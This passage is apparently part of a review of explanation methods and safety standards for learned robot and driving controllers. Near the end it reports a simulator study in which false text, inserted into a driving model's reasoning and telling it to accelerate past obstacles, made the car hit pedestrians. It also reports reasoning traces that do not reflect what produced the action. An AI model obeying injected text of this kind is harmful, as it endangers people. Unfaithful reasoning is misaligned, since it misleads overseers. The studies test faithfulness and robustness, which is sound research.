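L = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ)

Here Z is the number of positions in a map, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, with 14 × 14 cells for some networks. Because of the ReLU step, it shows only regions that raise the chosen output, which can hide evidence an engineer needs for a hazard analysis. If glare suppressed the braking, a heatmap for "brake" won't highlight the glare, and the engineer will find it only by making a second heatmap for "do not brake".

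Many VLAs start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several steps, so they need a different calculation. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) combines the relevance of each input over all these steps. It multiplies the network's attention weights, which set how strongly one piece of information draws on another, by the corresponding gradients and keeps the positive values. It produces a 16 × 16 grid for each camera, a score for each word of the instruction, and scores for eight numbers that describe the robot's own state.

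Agrawal and colleagues argue that such scores can expose hazards that a high success rate hides. A robot that seems to grasp glassware by its shape may be relying on a fixture or on lighting that happened to go with the object's position, and could crush the glass when the lighting changes. They compute gradients of the squared size of the network's output, so an input that changes only the direction of a movement may score low. *STAR* (2026), which presents a method for steering VLAs, holds the direction of the action fixed when it computes gradients. Without the steering, the gradients were often weak on the object the robot was meant to handle, or spread over the robot and the background. An engineer could take this pattern as a reason to test the robot against new backgrounds.

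### From one decision to untested conditions

Integrated gradients, another common attribution method, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input b, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα

Like Shapley values, these scores are "complete", meaning they add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that completeness is a drawback for predicting what the model will do when an input changes.

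For example, suppose braking force f depends only on glare, and the controller brakes equally hard at the baseline glare level of 0 and at today's level of 5. Completeness then makes the score for glare f(5) − f(0) = 0, even though the controller may stop braking altogether at level 6.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, and to neural networks of reasonable size. It shows that someone using only the scores is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls when an input changes, or whether it depends on that input at all. This is a worst-case result, but they also found the methods unreliable on eight standard datasets. The plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on altered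 inputs. A driving team can do this in a simulator and may then not need the attribution.

An input that matters only in rare situations can have a low average Shapley value, which engineers could easily mistake for evidence that the input is harmless. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a controller that follows another car using five inputs: the gap and two components of each car's speed. Two of the inputs, apparently the cars' sideways speeds, had low average Shapley values, and the paper suggests that developers could remove them. But the car ahead rarely swerves in ordinary car-following, so if sideways speed matters only when it does, the average score will be low however important sideways speed is for safety.

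### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input or to earlier actions that would have led to a different outcome. For a change to the input, the method usually searches for the smallest one that works:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, y′ the different output and d a measure of how much has changed. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example from driving research in which removing a pedestrian from the scene changes the controller's decision from "Stop" to "Go".

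Counterfactuals distinguish the AND controller from the OR controller. Hiding a nearby obstacle is enough to keep the AND controller from braking, but the OR controller still brakes unless the obstacle is also far away. Counterfactuals can therefore help engineers fill in the causes column of a hazard analysis, particularly if they start from a safe decision and search for the smallest change that makes it unsafe.

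The result depends heavily on the distance measure d. If d measures pixel differences, the smallest change may be a speckle pattern that no camera would record. The smallest change in named features may alter many of them at once, as with the Rotterdam model, where it altered 70. A counterfactual also doesn't show how often the dangerous change occurs on real roads, or whether other changes would have the same effect.

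In health care, a counterfactual about a policy's advice is easier to obtain than one about the patient. Engineers can lower the recorded blood pressure and rerun a dosing policy to see whether it would have recommended vasopressin, but they cannot observe how the same patient's illness would have progressed under different conditions.

### Surrogate trees

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the controller. Developers run the controller in many situations, record its actions and fit a tree to the records. One branch might be "if an obstacle is within 20 metres and the gap is closing, brake". They usually report the tree's fidelity, which is the share of N recorded decisions on which the tree T and the controller π agree:

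fidelity = (number of situations s where T(s) = π(s)) / N

A moderately sized tree is a global explanation well suited to hazard analysis. It pairs conditions with actions, as a HAZOP table does, and engineers can check every branch for unsafe behaviour. Its weakness is the fidelity figure, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that a tree agrees with the controller on 99.9% of 100,000 decisions, so it disagrees on 100. If 50 of the 100,000 decisions were dangerous, the tree could disagree with the controller on all 50 or on none of them and still have the same overall fidelity. Overall fidelity would have to reach 99.995% to guarantee, on its own, that the tree disagrees on no more than five dangerous decisions.

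The errors probably also cluster in dangerous situations, because these are rare in the records and getting them right barely improves the overall fit. Developers can reduce the problem by reporting fidelity separately for the dangerous decisions. But even if the tree agrees with the controller on all 50, the true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence). This check also covers only dangers that someone has already identified.

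A tree that splits on individual pixels would be unreadable, so surrogates for camera-based systems need named inputs. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a project in which researchers trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict a detector's performance from facts about the surroundings, then used Shapley values to estimate how much each fact mattered. Such an explanation describes conditions on the road, so it could suggest triggering conditions directly, but only from among the facts that somebody recorded.

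### Reward decomposition and summaries of behaviour

A controller trained by reinforcement learning often contains an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, include in their survey a method that divides this estimate by source of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Consider the hospital delivery robot that speeds up when a patient appears. Suppose its developers had rewarded it separately for punctuality and for keeping its distance from people, and that the estimates were as follows (the figures are invented).

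| Action | Punctuality | Distance from people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Speed up | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Speeding up gains 3.0 for punctuality and loses 2.0 for distance, so the robot speeds up. This supports the cause that was only a conjecture in the HAZOP table, and gives the engineers a reason to change the reward. They would still need to check whether the estimates are right. The 2.0 for distance might mean that the robot will pass close to the patient to be punctual, or that it has not detected the patient properly, and changing the reward would fix only the first problem. The method also can't reveal harms that had no reward or penalty, and it doesn't apply to controllers trained only by imitation.

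Developers can also summarise a controller's behaviour by selecting a few short clips from thousands of hours of operation. One way to choose them is by how much the action seems to matter:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A large I(s) means that the controller's estimated reward is much lower for its worst action than for its best. People who watch the clips may notice a bad habit that no average would show, such as cutting close to doorways. But the selection relies on the controller's own estimates. If the robot does not detect a patient behind a walking frame, its estimate for driving on includes no penalty, so I(s) is small and the summary leaves out the most important clip.

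### Concept layers and sparse autoencoders

A concept layer forces a network to express its input as named concepts before it chooses an action:

c = g(x), a = h(c)

The first part of the network, g, turns the image x into scores for concepts such as "pedestrian ahead" or "lane closed". The second part, h, receives only these scores as input. Developers train g on images that people have labelled with the concepts. Researchers have tested one concept-based network on a robotaxi.

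If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, an engineer can look at the score for "pedestrian ahead". A low score points to a fault in perception, while a high one means the fault is probably in h. The engineer can also raise the score by hand and see whether the car would then have braked. These checks restore some of the inspection that a modular stack allowed. However, if the network has no concept for roadworks, the scores can't show that it has misinterpreted them. A score can also carry information beyond its label. For example, if "pedestrian ahead" is always slightly higher at night, h may learn to use that difference.

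A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in a network that developers have already trained, without labels. It takes the network's internal activity at some layer, a list of numbers h (a different h from the one above), and splits it into a much longer list of features z. An encoder computes the features, and a decoder uses them to reconstruct the original activity:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

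loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the loss small. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. A layer with 4,000 numbers might yield 60,000 features, with only about 50 active at once. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly, such as "cyclist".

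An autoencoder's features could reveal hazards that nobody had thought to label. An engineer might find a "cyclist" feature that becomes inactive in glare, or a feature for roadside advertisements that activates before unexplained braking. A feature can be active without affecting the action, so the engineer has to switch it off and run the network again to see whether the action changes. The feature's name is also only a guess based on the examples someone examined. Rare conditions add little to the average loss, so the autoencoder may never form a feature for a wheelchair user at night. The relevant activity then ends up in the reconstruction error, where no one is likely to look.

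### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a directed graph with equations that states which variables cause which. Each variable Xᵢ depends on its direct causes and on a term Uᵢ for everything outside the model:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

An engineer can use the equations to compute the effect of an intervention, written "do". Suppose the controller that fails more often in glare fails by missing cyclists. The graph has arrows from "low sun" to "glare" and to "long shadows", and the engineer has to decide which of these has an arrow to "missed cyclist". If only "long shadows" does, then P(miss | glare) is high, but P(miss | do(no glare)) is the same as the ordinary rate of misses. A hood over the lens would not reduce the misses, but training on more scenes with long shadows might. Of all these methods, a correct causal model comes closest to showing an engineer which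 countermeasure to choose.

An investigator can also apply the same equations to a single accident. Watson and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of the probability that x was a necessary cause of y. It is the probability that y would not have happened without x, given that both happened. To compute it, the investigator estimates the outside terms Uᵢ from the accident record, removes x and solves the equations again.

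The graph is hard to get right. Several graphs may fit the same data, and a missing variable can make the computed effects wrong. Engineers can check some arrows by changing the glare and the shadows separately in a simulator, provided that it renders both realistically. Even a correct graph can't predict the effect of a condition that nobody thought to include.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes to justify an action before or while it acts. In a VLA that writes the trace r first, the probability of producing that trace and then action a from input x is

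P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) × P(a | r, x)

Because the last term contains both r and x, the action can depend on the image in ways that the text leaves out. For example, a car might output "slowing for the pedestrian" when it is actually slowing because of a parked van. If the model generates the text after choosing the action, the text can't have influenced the choice.

Sometimes a separate model generates the text. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed six short driving videos to Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about video. It explained the ordinary scenes correctly. But in one video a car was turning right, and when they asked why it was turning left, the model answered that it was turning left to avoid oncoming traffic. In another, the car drove through a red light and the model answered that the light had turned green. Video-LLaVA had no access to the controllers, so even its correct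 answers were inferences from what the cars did.

A hazard analyst can quickly draw hypotheses from a trace because it is in plain language. Repeated mentions of a closed lane where there is none, for example, are worth investigating. A sensible trace is much weaker evidence that the car is safe, since the model can produce the same sentence whatever caused the action.

### Which methods driving researchers use

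Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 for papers on explanation in driving that mentioned safety or trust. They selected papers that proposed something concrete, such as an algorithm or framework, and sorted the methods into five groups:

- Auxiliary explanations, which the driving system produces as a by-product or which researchers draw from its internal activity. These include heatmaps, attention weights and sentences.
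- Models that people can interpret by design, such as decision trees or networks with concept layers.
- Interpretable monitors, which check the output of an opaque system.
- Interpretable surrogates. The review places SHAP here, although SHAP produces scores for inputs.
- Interpretable safety validation, which generates difficult situations for testing.

The review lists about 35 papers on auxiliary explanations, by far the largest group, and all but three of them explain single decisions. It also lists about 22 papers on interpretable design, about a dozen on monitors, ten on surrogates and only five on validation. Nearly all the work on end-to-end driving systems concerns auxiliary explanations. Researchers have concentrated on local methods, although a hazard analysis needs explanations that hold across many situations.

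Across the four larger groups, the review's tables record user studies for only seven papers. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that heatmaps can be fragile and that attention weights may look plausible but be wrong. Because their search included only papers that mentioned safety or trust, the proportions may not hold for explanation research as a whole. The reviewed papers also predate most VLAs for driving, and the review hardly covers large generative models.

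### The safety benefits that advocates expect

Atakishiyev and colleagues name five ways explanations could make end-to-end driving safer. The table lists each one with the kind of evidence that would support it.

| Expected benefit | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Passengers or safety drivers will know when to intervene | People intervene more accurately, and in time, when they have the explanation |
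| Enhance | Engineers will find faults after an incident and correct them | Engineers find more real faults, and their corrections reduce failures |
| Defend | Explanations will expose security weaknesses | Security teams find attacks that other tests miss |
| Adapt | Developers will learn how the system handles rare situations and refine it | Predictions from explanations hold in situations outside the training data |
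| Comply | Authorities will be able to check decisions against regulations | Assessors reject more unsafe systems without rejecting more safe ones |

For control, Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which security researchers put a black sticker on a 35 mph speed sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. They suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could prompt someone in the car to slow it down. This would work only if the message gave the speed limit the controller was using, and if the person noticed it and reacted quickly enough.

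"Enhance" and "adapt" are closest to the safety engineer's problem. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) make a similar claim about certification. They expect explanations to reveal how a model fails long before its performance scores do. They propose treating inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain, and they want engineers to check whether it relies on physically meaningful features. They argue for a research programme but do not test their argument on robots. They also warn that explanations written to resemble human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding, and they want researchers to validate explanations as rigorously as models.

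## What safety standards ask for and which explanations could supply it

An explanation can help certify a robot only if it supplies evidence that an assessor needs. Safety standards mostly specify results, such as a list of hazards or proof that a risk is acceptably low, and let manufacturers choose their methods. Only some standards mention explanations of a learned model.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as a short circuit that disables the power steering. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could avoid harm. A higher rating requires stricter development. A learned controller can miss a cyclist in glare without malfunctioning in this sense. ISO 21448 (2022), a response to such cases, requires engineers to search for triggering conditions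 such as glare and to reduce the number of scenarios, known and unknown, in which a car without faults behaves unsafely. Neither standard is specific to machine learning.

According to Priyadershi, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), the document on AI in road vehicles, treats explainability as a safety-related property and describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in the model, producing an AI error that spreads through the system. Engineers must identify these errors, faults and weaknesses in their safety analysis. The techniques it lists for this include causal Bayesian networks, which are graphs of causes with probabilities attached.

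AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, applies to autonomous systems in general. Its six stages run from defining the scope of the work to deployment, and they produce a safety case for the learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Health care

ISO 14971 (2019), the main risk-management standard for medical devices, would apply to a surgical robot. Manufacturers must identify hazards and the foreseeable sequences of events that could lead to harm, control the risks, and keep collecting information once the device is on sale. The standard doesn't require them to explain an algorithm, but an opaque algorithm makes these sequences hard to complete. For the vasopressin policy, an engineer can write that the policy recommends the drug too late, the doctor follows the advice and the patient's blood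 pressure stays too low, but doesn't know what in the patient's record caused the late advice.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and monitoring after deployment. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, finds that they don't define what evidence of transparency an AI system needs. He attributes this to their having been developed for deterministic software, where the same input always gives the same output. This explains only part of the problem, because many trained neural networks are also deterministic, yet their response to a new patient is hard to predict.

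### Transparency for certifiers and investigators

IEEE 7001 is a standard on transparency for autonomous systems of all kinds. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft they helped to write. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. These are the levels for investigators of robot accidents:

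| Level | What investigators receive |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that also contains high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log as well |

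At the lowest level, certifiers receive a technical specification and documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system. At higher levels, they may also receive source code, everything needed to repeat the tests, and information about what the training data contains and where it came from. A manufacturer can supply all of this without explaining how the network makes its decisions.

Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to a fictional vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. They consider level 3 enough for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, the learned delivery robot on the hospital ward would need level 4, but it is unclear what its log should contain. A programmed robot can log the rule it applied, but a robot controlled by an end-to-end network would have to log the output of an explanation method, such as a reasoning trace.

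The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action, which should exclude a plausible but false trace. However, assessors check whether the property required for a level is present, and the draft does not specify how to check that a logged reason is true. Its drafters debated whether to require explanations at all, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors that a plain log would not. To comply, a manufacturer needs to reach only level 1 for one group, which a user manual can achieve.

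### European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers many machines, including factory and warehouse robots. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as van der Zwaan (2026) reports. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", manufacturers must assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves, and must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do "and why".

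The requirement to explain why appears under ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' fatigue and stress. It does not oblige manufacturers to give safety engineers an explanation or to test whether the stated reason is the real one. The regulation also requires safety software in self-evolving machines to record data on its decisions. Manufacturers must keep the data for a year, but only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies.

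These duties depend on what counts as self-evolving. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that even a model trained before sale may qualify if it adapts during operation. Intertek sells certification services, so it benefits from a broad reading. Under a narrow reading, a network with fixed parameters might not be subject to the duties, although it would be just as opaque. The classification also affects who checks the product, because the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour.

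The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and transparency towards the organisations that use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product or is itself such a product. A safety component is one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A learned motion controller probably meets the second condition, even if its purpose is to move goods.

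The same amendment removed machinery from the group of products directly subject to the high-risk duties. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, also by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain in that group, while cars were already outside it.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to the change on behalf of European trade unions. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They fear that the replacement rules will be weaker and that machinery will lack AI-specific safeguards until 2028. Manufacturers of medical devices have until the same date, so machinery gains no extra delay if the Commission meets its deadline. The unions' doubts about what the replacement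 rules will contain are harder to dismiss, because the new requirements do not yet exist.

Manufacturers can show compliance with the AI Act by following harmonised standards, European standards recognised for that purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems so far, which covers quality management. The others are still in development, so no harmonised standard yet defines what kind of explanation would meet the transparency duty.

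### Nineteen criteria and six kinds of explanation

In June 2026, Priyadershi and three colleagues at NVIDIA tried to establish which explanations could meet the requirements for driving. They searched ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS for clauses that require explanatory evidence, explicitly or by implication. From these they derived 19 criteria across seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. Hazard identification has four criteria:

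- H1: the explanation contains a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour.
- H2: it gives the size of the effect.
- H3: it controls for confounding, for example by separating glare from the long shadows that accompany it.
- H4: it lists triggering conditions.

For each criterion, the team gave a method 2 points if its type of output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it partly satisfies it and 0 if it cannot. On H1, a structural causal model gets 2 because its graph consists of directed arrows, while SHAP gets 0 because it produces a ranked list of inputs, which has no arrows however accurate the ranking is.

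The team then calculated a gap for each stage:

Δ = (best score of a causal method − best score of any other method) / (2 × number of criteria)

The denominator is the maximum score. For hazard identification, the structural causal model scores 8 out of 8, and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is therefore

Δ = (8 − 3) / (2 × 4) = 62.5%

The team calls a stage "causal-necessary" if the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also qualify, each with a gap of 50%. At the other four stages, causal methods have no advantage, and reasoning traces score higher for model development.

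The following table adds up the results over all 19 criteria, with the points calculated from the team's counts. The maximum is 38.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly | Fails | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

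Priyadershi also checked the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues and a second survey to see how often driving researchers use these methods. Neither listed any use of structural causal models or causal tracing, the two methods with the highest totals.

### The right type of output can still be wrong

The scores measure whether a method produces the right type of output, but that output can still be incorrect. A causal model that attributes missed cyclists to glare when the cause is long shadows still gets full marks on H1. Priyadershi accepts this limitation and describes the right type of output as necessary but not sufficient.

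The team's own pilot shows how large the difference can be. The researchers took 1,996 clips of real driving and made an average of 39 disturbed versions of each. They used several strengths of seven types of disturbance: brightness, darkness, image noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor. They then examined how an NVIDIA VLA responded and applied three of the six explanation methods to the results.

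A program built the structural causal model from the data as a directed graph. The graph connected only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and noise) to changes in the car's planned path. Fog appeared when the team relaxed the statistical threshold, but rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor never did. A simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed that all seven had an effect, so an engineer who relied on the graph could have left rain out of the hazard analysis.

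Priyadershi describes that simple comparison as correlational, which seems too modest because the researchers added the disturbances themselves. The comparison was therefore a controlled experiment, and it measured the effect of all seven disturbances without any explanation method.

The team tested SHAP on "silent failures", in which the end of the planned path moved by more than a metre but the VLA's reasoning trace did not change. SHAP placed the active disturbance among its top five inputs in 52.9% of the matched cases. In one case, extra brightness moved the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. This is not a clean test of SHAP, because the scores explained a separate statistical model that predicted how far the path would move, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in new clips.

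The researchers also tested whether a program could learn to identify the disturbance from its effects further down the chain, as an accident investigator might have to. It was right 30.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 30.8% of the time, so the program had learned nothing useful.

Reasoning traces were a partial warning sign. In the quarter of disturbed clips where the VLA's planned path changed most, some part of the trace changed in 48.4% of clips. In the rest, the trace stayed the same even though the planned path was very different.

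### Weaknesses of the scoring

The NVIDIA team wrote the criteria and did the scoring. It plans to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original scores, and has promised to downgrade any verdict they dispute. The result does not obviously favour the company, whose own driving models produce reasoning traces as explanations. The team also calculated that if any one score were a step too generous, the gaps would fall to 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management, all still above the threshold.

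This check does not cover a different reading of the standards, which could change many scores at once. The team interprets "causal" evidence in Judea Pearl's interventional sense, as evidence of what would happen if someone changed the cause, but engineers often use the word for a well-reasoned account of how an accident could happen. Priyadershi acknowledges that other readings would favour causal methods less. The team also inferred H2 and H3 from the clauses, whereas H1 and H4 follow the wording closely. Without H2 and H3, the causal model would score 4 out of 4 and no other method could score more than 3. The causal model's lead would be at least 25%, but it might no longer reach the threshold.

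The scoring also judges each method on its own, although a safety case combines evidence from many sources. Engineers already draw directed chains in fault trees and STPA scenarios. They could use SHAP to find a suspicious input, vary that input in a simulator to measure its effect, and add the result to a fault tree. Together these steps could meet all four criteria for hazard identification, even though SHAP alone fails H1. Priyadershi allows SHAP as a screening tool, provided that nobody presents its scores as the main causal evidence. The study therefore gives good reason to reject a ranked list as proof of a cause, but it does not establish that every manufacturer needs a structural causal model.

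### A proposal for NHS safety files

Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, takes almost the opposite approach to SHAP. His Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) would add explanations to the documents that DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require. It has five checkpoints:

- Hazard identification: summaries of which inputs the model relies on go into the hazard log.
- Validation: explanations of individual predictions show whether the model's reasoning agrees with clinical knowledge.
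- Clinical evaluation: clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations.
- Risk control: the safety case connects the explanations to the measures taken against each hazard.
- Monitoring after release: regular checks look for changes in the explanations over time.

A simulated early-warning system for sepsis illustrates the framework. SHAP scores averaged over many patients showed that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count, and little on breathing rate and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). The risk that the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms was therefore added to the hazard log. After the developers added data and retrained the model, the SHAP scores were more balanced. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, gave explanations that agreed with medical knowledge.

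The first half of this example is a plausible use of SHAP. A clinician who knows that lactate matters in sepsis can see from the ranking that the model gives it little weight, and can supply the causal link that the ranking lacks. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much weight a driving network should give each pixel.

The second half is much weaker safety evidence. The hazard was that the model would miss patients, but Gigiu does not report whether the retrained model missed fewer of them. More balanced scores show only that the explanation changed. The new model might rely more on lactate and still miss the same patients, or raise so many false alarms that nurses ignore it. A test on records of patients with unusual symptoms would address the hazard directly.

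Gigiu is also inconsistent about how much explanations should count. He describes them as corroborative and wants them to complement tests of performance and bias, but elsewhere calls them "core safety evidence". The corroborative role fits better with his warning that SHAP and LIME can give different results depending on how they sample the data.

When Gigiu published the framework in November 2025, nobody had tried it in a live NHS setting. He proposed a pilot in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK medicines regulator tests ways of regulating medical AI, and planned to build a working prototype. He recommended starting with lower-risk uses such as clinical documentation before moving to systems that diagnose patients or plan treatment.

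## Tests of whether explanations match what the controller does

A manufacturer can supply the type of explanation a standard calls for without checking that it is true. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the behaviour, rather than just sounding plausible. Researchers test it by intervening and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. If a heatmap suggests that a car is braking for a cyclist, they remove the cyclist from the image. If they have named a feature inside the network "cyclist", they switch it off. If the model outputs text stating that the car is slowing for a cyclist, they replace it with a description of a clear road. When the behaviour doesn't change as expected, the explanation is in doubt, but it may still be true, because a car with two good reasons to brake will still brake when one of them is gone.

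### Early warnings about heatmaps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the heatmaps. Randomising the parameters erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that explains learned behaviour should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, still produced much the same heatmap, apparently because it mostly traces edges in the image. Passing this weak test shows only that a method's heatmaps depend on the network's trained parameters.

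Atrey, Clary and Jensen studied this question in controllers in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), using agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a heatmap highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers mirrored the wall, but it did not reappear there in the same form. In another game, Amidar, they altered the score shown on the screen. Some alterations harmed the agent's play more than others, yet the heatmaps stayed similar. The researchers concluded that heatmaps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which experiments then have to test. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, two years later, gave a general reason for this caution, since scores for one decision need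 not predict what happens when an input changes.

### Changing the written reason

A heatmap is calculated from the controller afterwards, whereas a VLA generates its own explanation, often before it acts, which makes the explanation look more trustworthy. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 driving methods, warns that text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action module produced the action.

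Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested this at Uber by running the ORION model and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo (R1 and 1.5) in CARLA, an open driving simulator. They first measured agreement, or how often the car's action matched the speeding up or slowing down described in the text. ORION's scores ranged from 74% to 100%, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5 scored much lower in places, including 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. The researchers attributed its low scores to timing, because the car slowed early and the text kept calling for deceleration when the car was barely moving.

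They then replaced the text while keeping everything else the same. As a control, they removed each model's own text and put it back by the same procedure. The path did not change in any of the 24 control experiments, so the procedure itself does not affect the path.

ORION responded to the text but not to its meaning. One passage that had accompanied braking shortened the path predicted for the next three seconds in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same passage with its words shuffled into nonsense shortened it in 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. A handwritten instruction to accelerate made the car brake more.

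Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, a false reason about a car ahead shortened the path for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, a false pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These shifts added up when the model was driving with the imaginary car in its text at every step, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal.

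Nguyen and colleagues also put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text telling the model that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time. Four runs is a very small sample, and a car that crashed half the time would still crash in all four about one time in 16. But the contrast with the normal runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

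ORION's text agreed best with its path but had no meaningful influence on its actions. The text and path tend to match because both respond to the same image. An engineer who chose between the models by agreement alone would have trusted the wrong model's explanations.

### Why two studies of Alpamayo 1.5 disagree

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. Their work consists mostly of 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes, such as whether the car would behave differently if a parked van were not there. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Models' scores on the questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the accuracy of their driving paths.

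Their evidence about influence comes from a smaller experiment on one scene, in which the car accelerates straight ahead through a green light. The team replaced the model's reasoning with each of five texts: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. They repeated this while hiding the camera images, the record of the car's recent motion, or both. If the text mattered, the five resulting paths should have spread apart. For Alpamayo 1.5, they stayed close together in every setting. For OpenREAD, another driving VLA, they spread somewhat with the images hidden and clearly with both inputs hidden.

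A third study, from the Korean research university KAIST, helps to settle the matter. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 recorded driving events in the input format it was built for. They edited the model's own reasons, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". A model may react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason and subtracted that effect:

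Δ = d(edited reason) − d(paraphrased reason)

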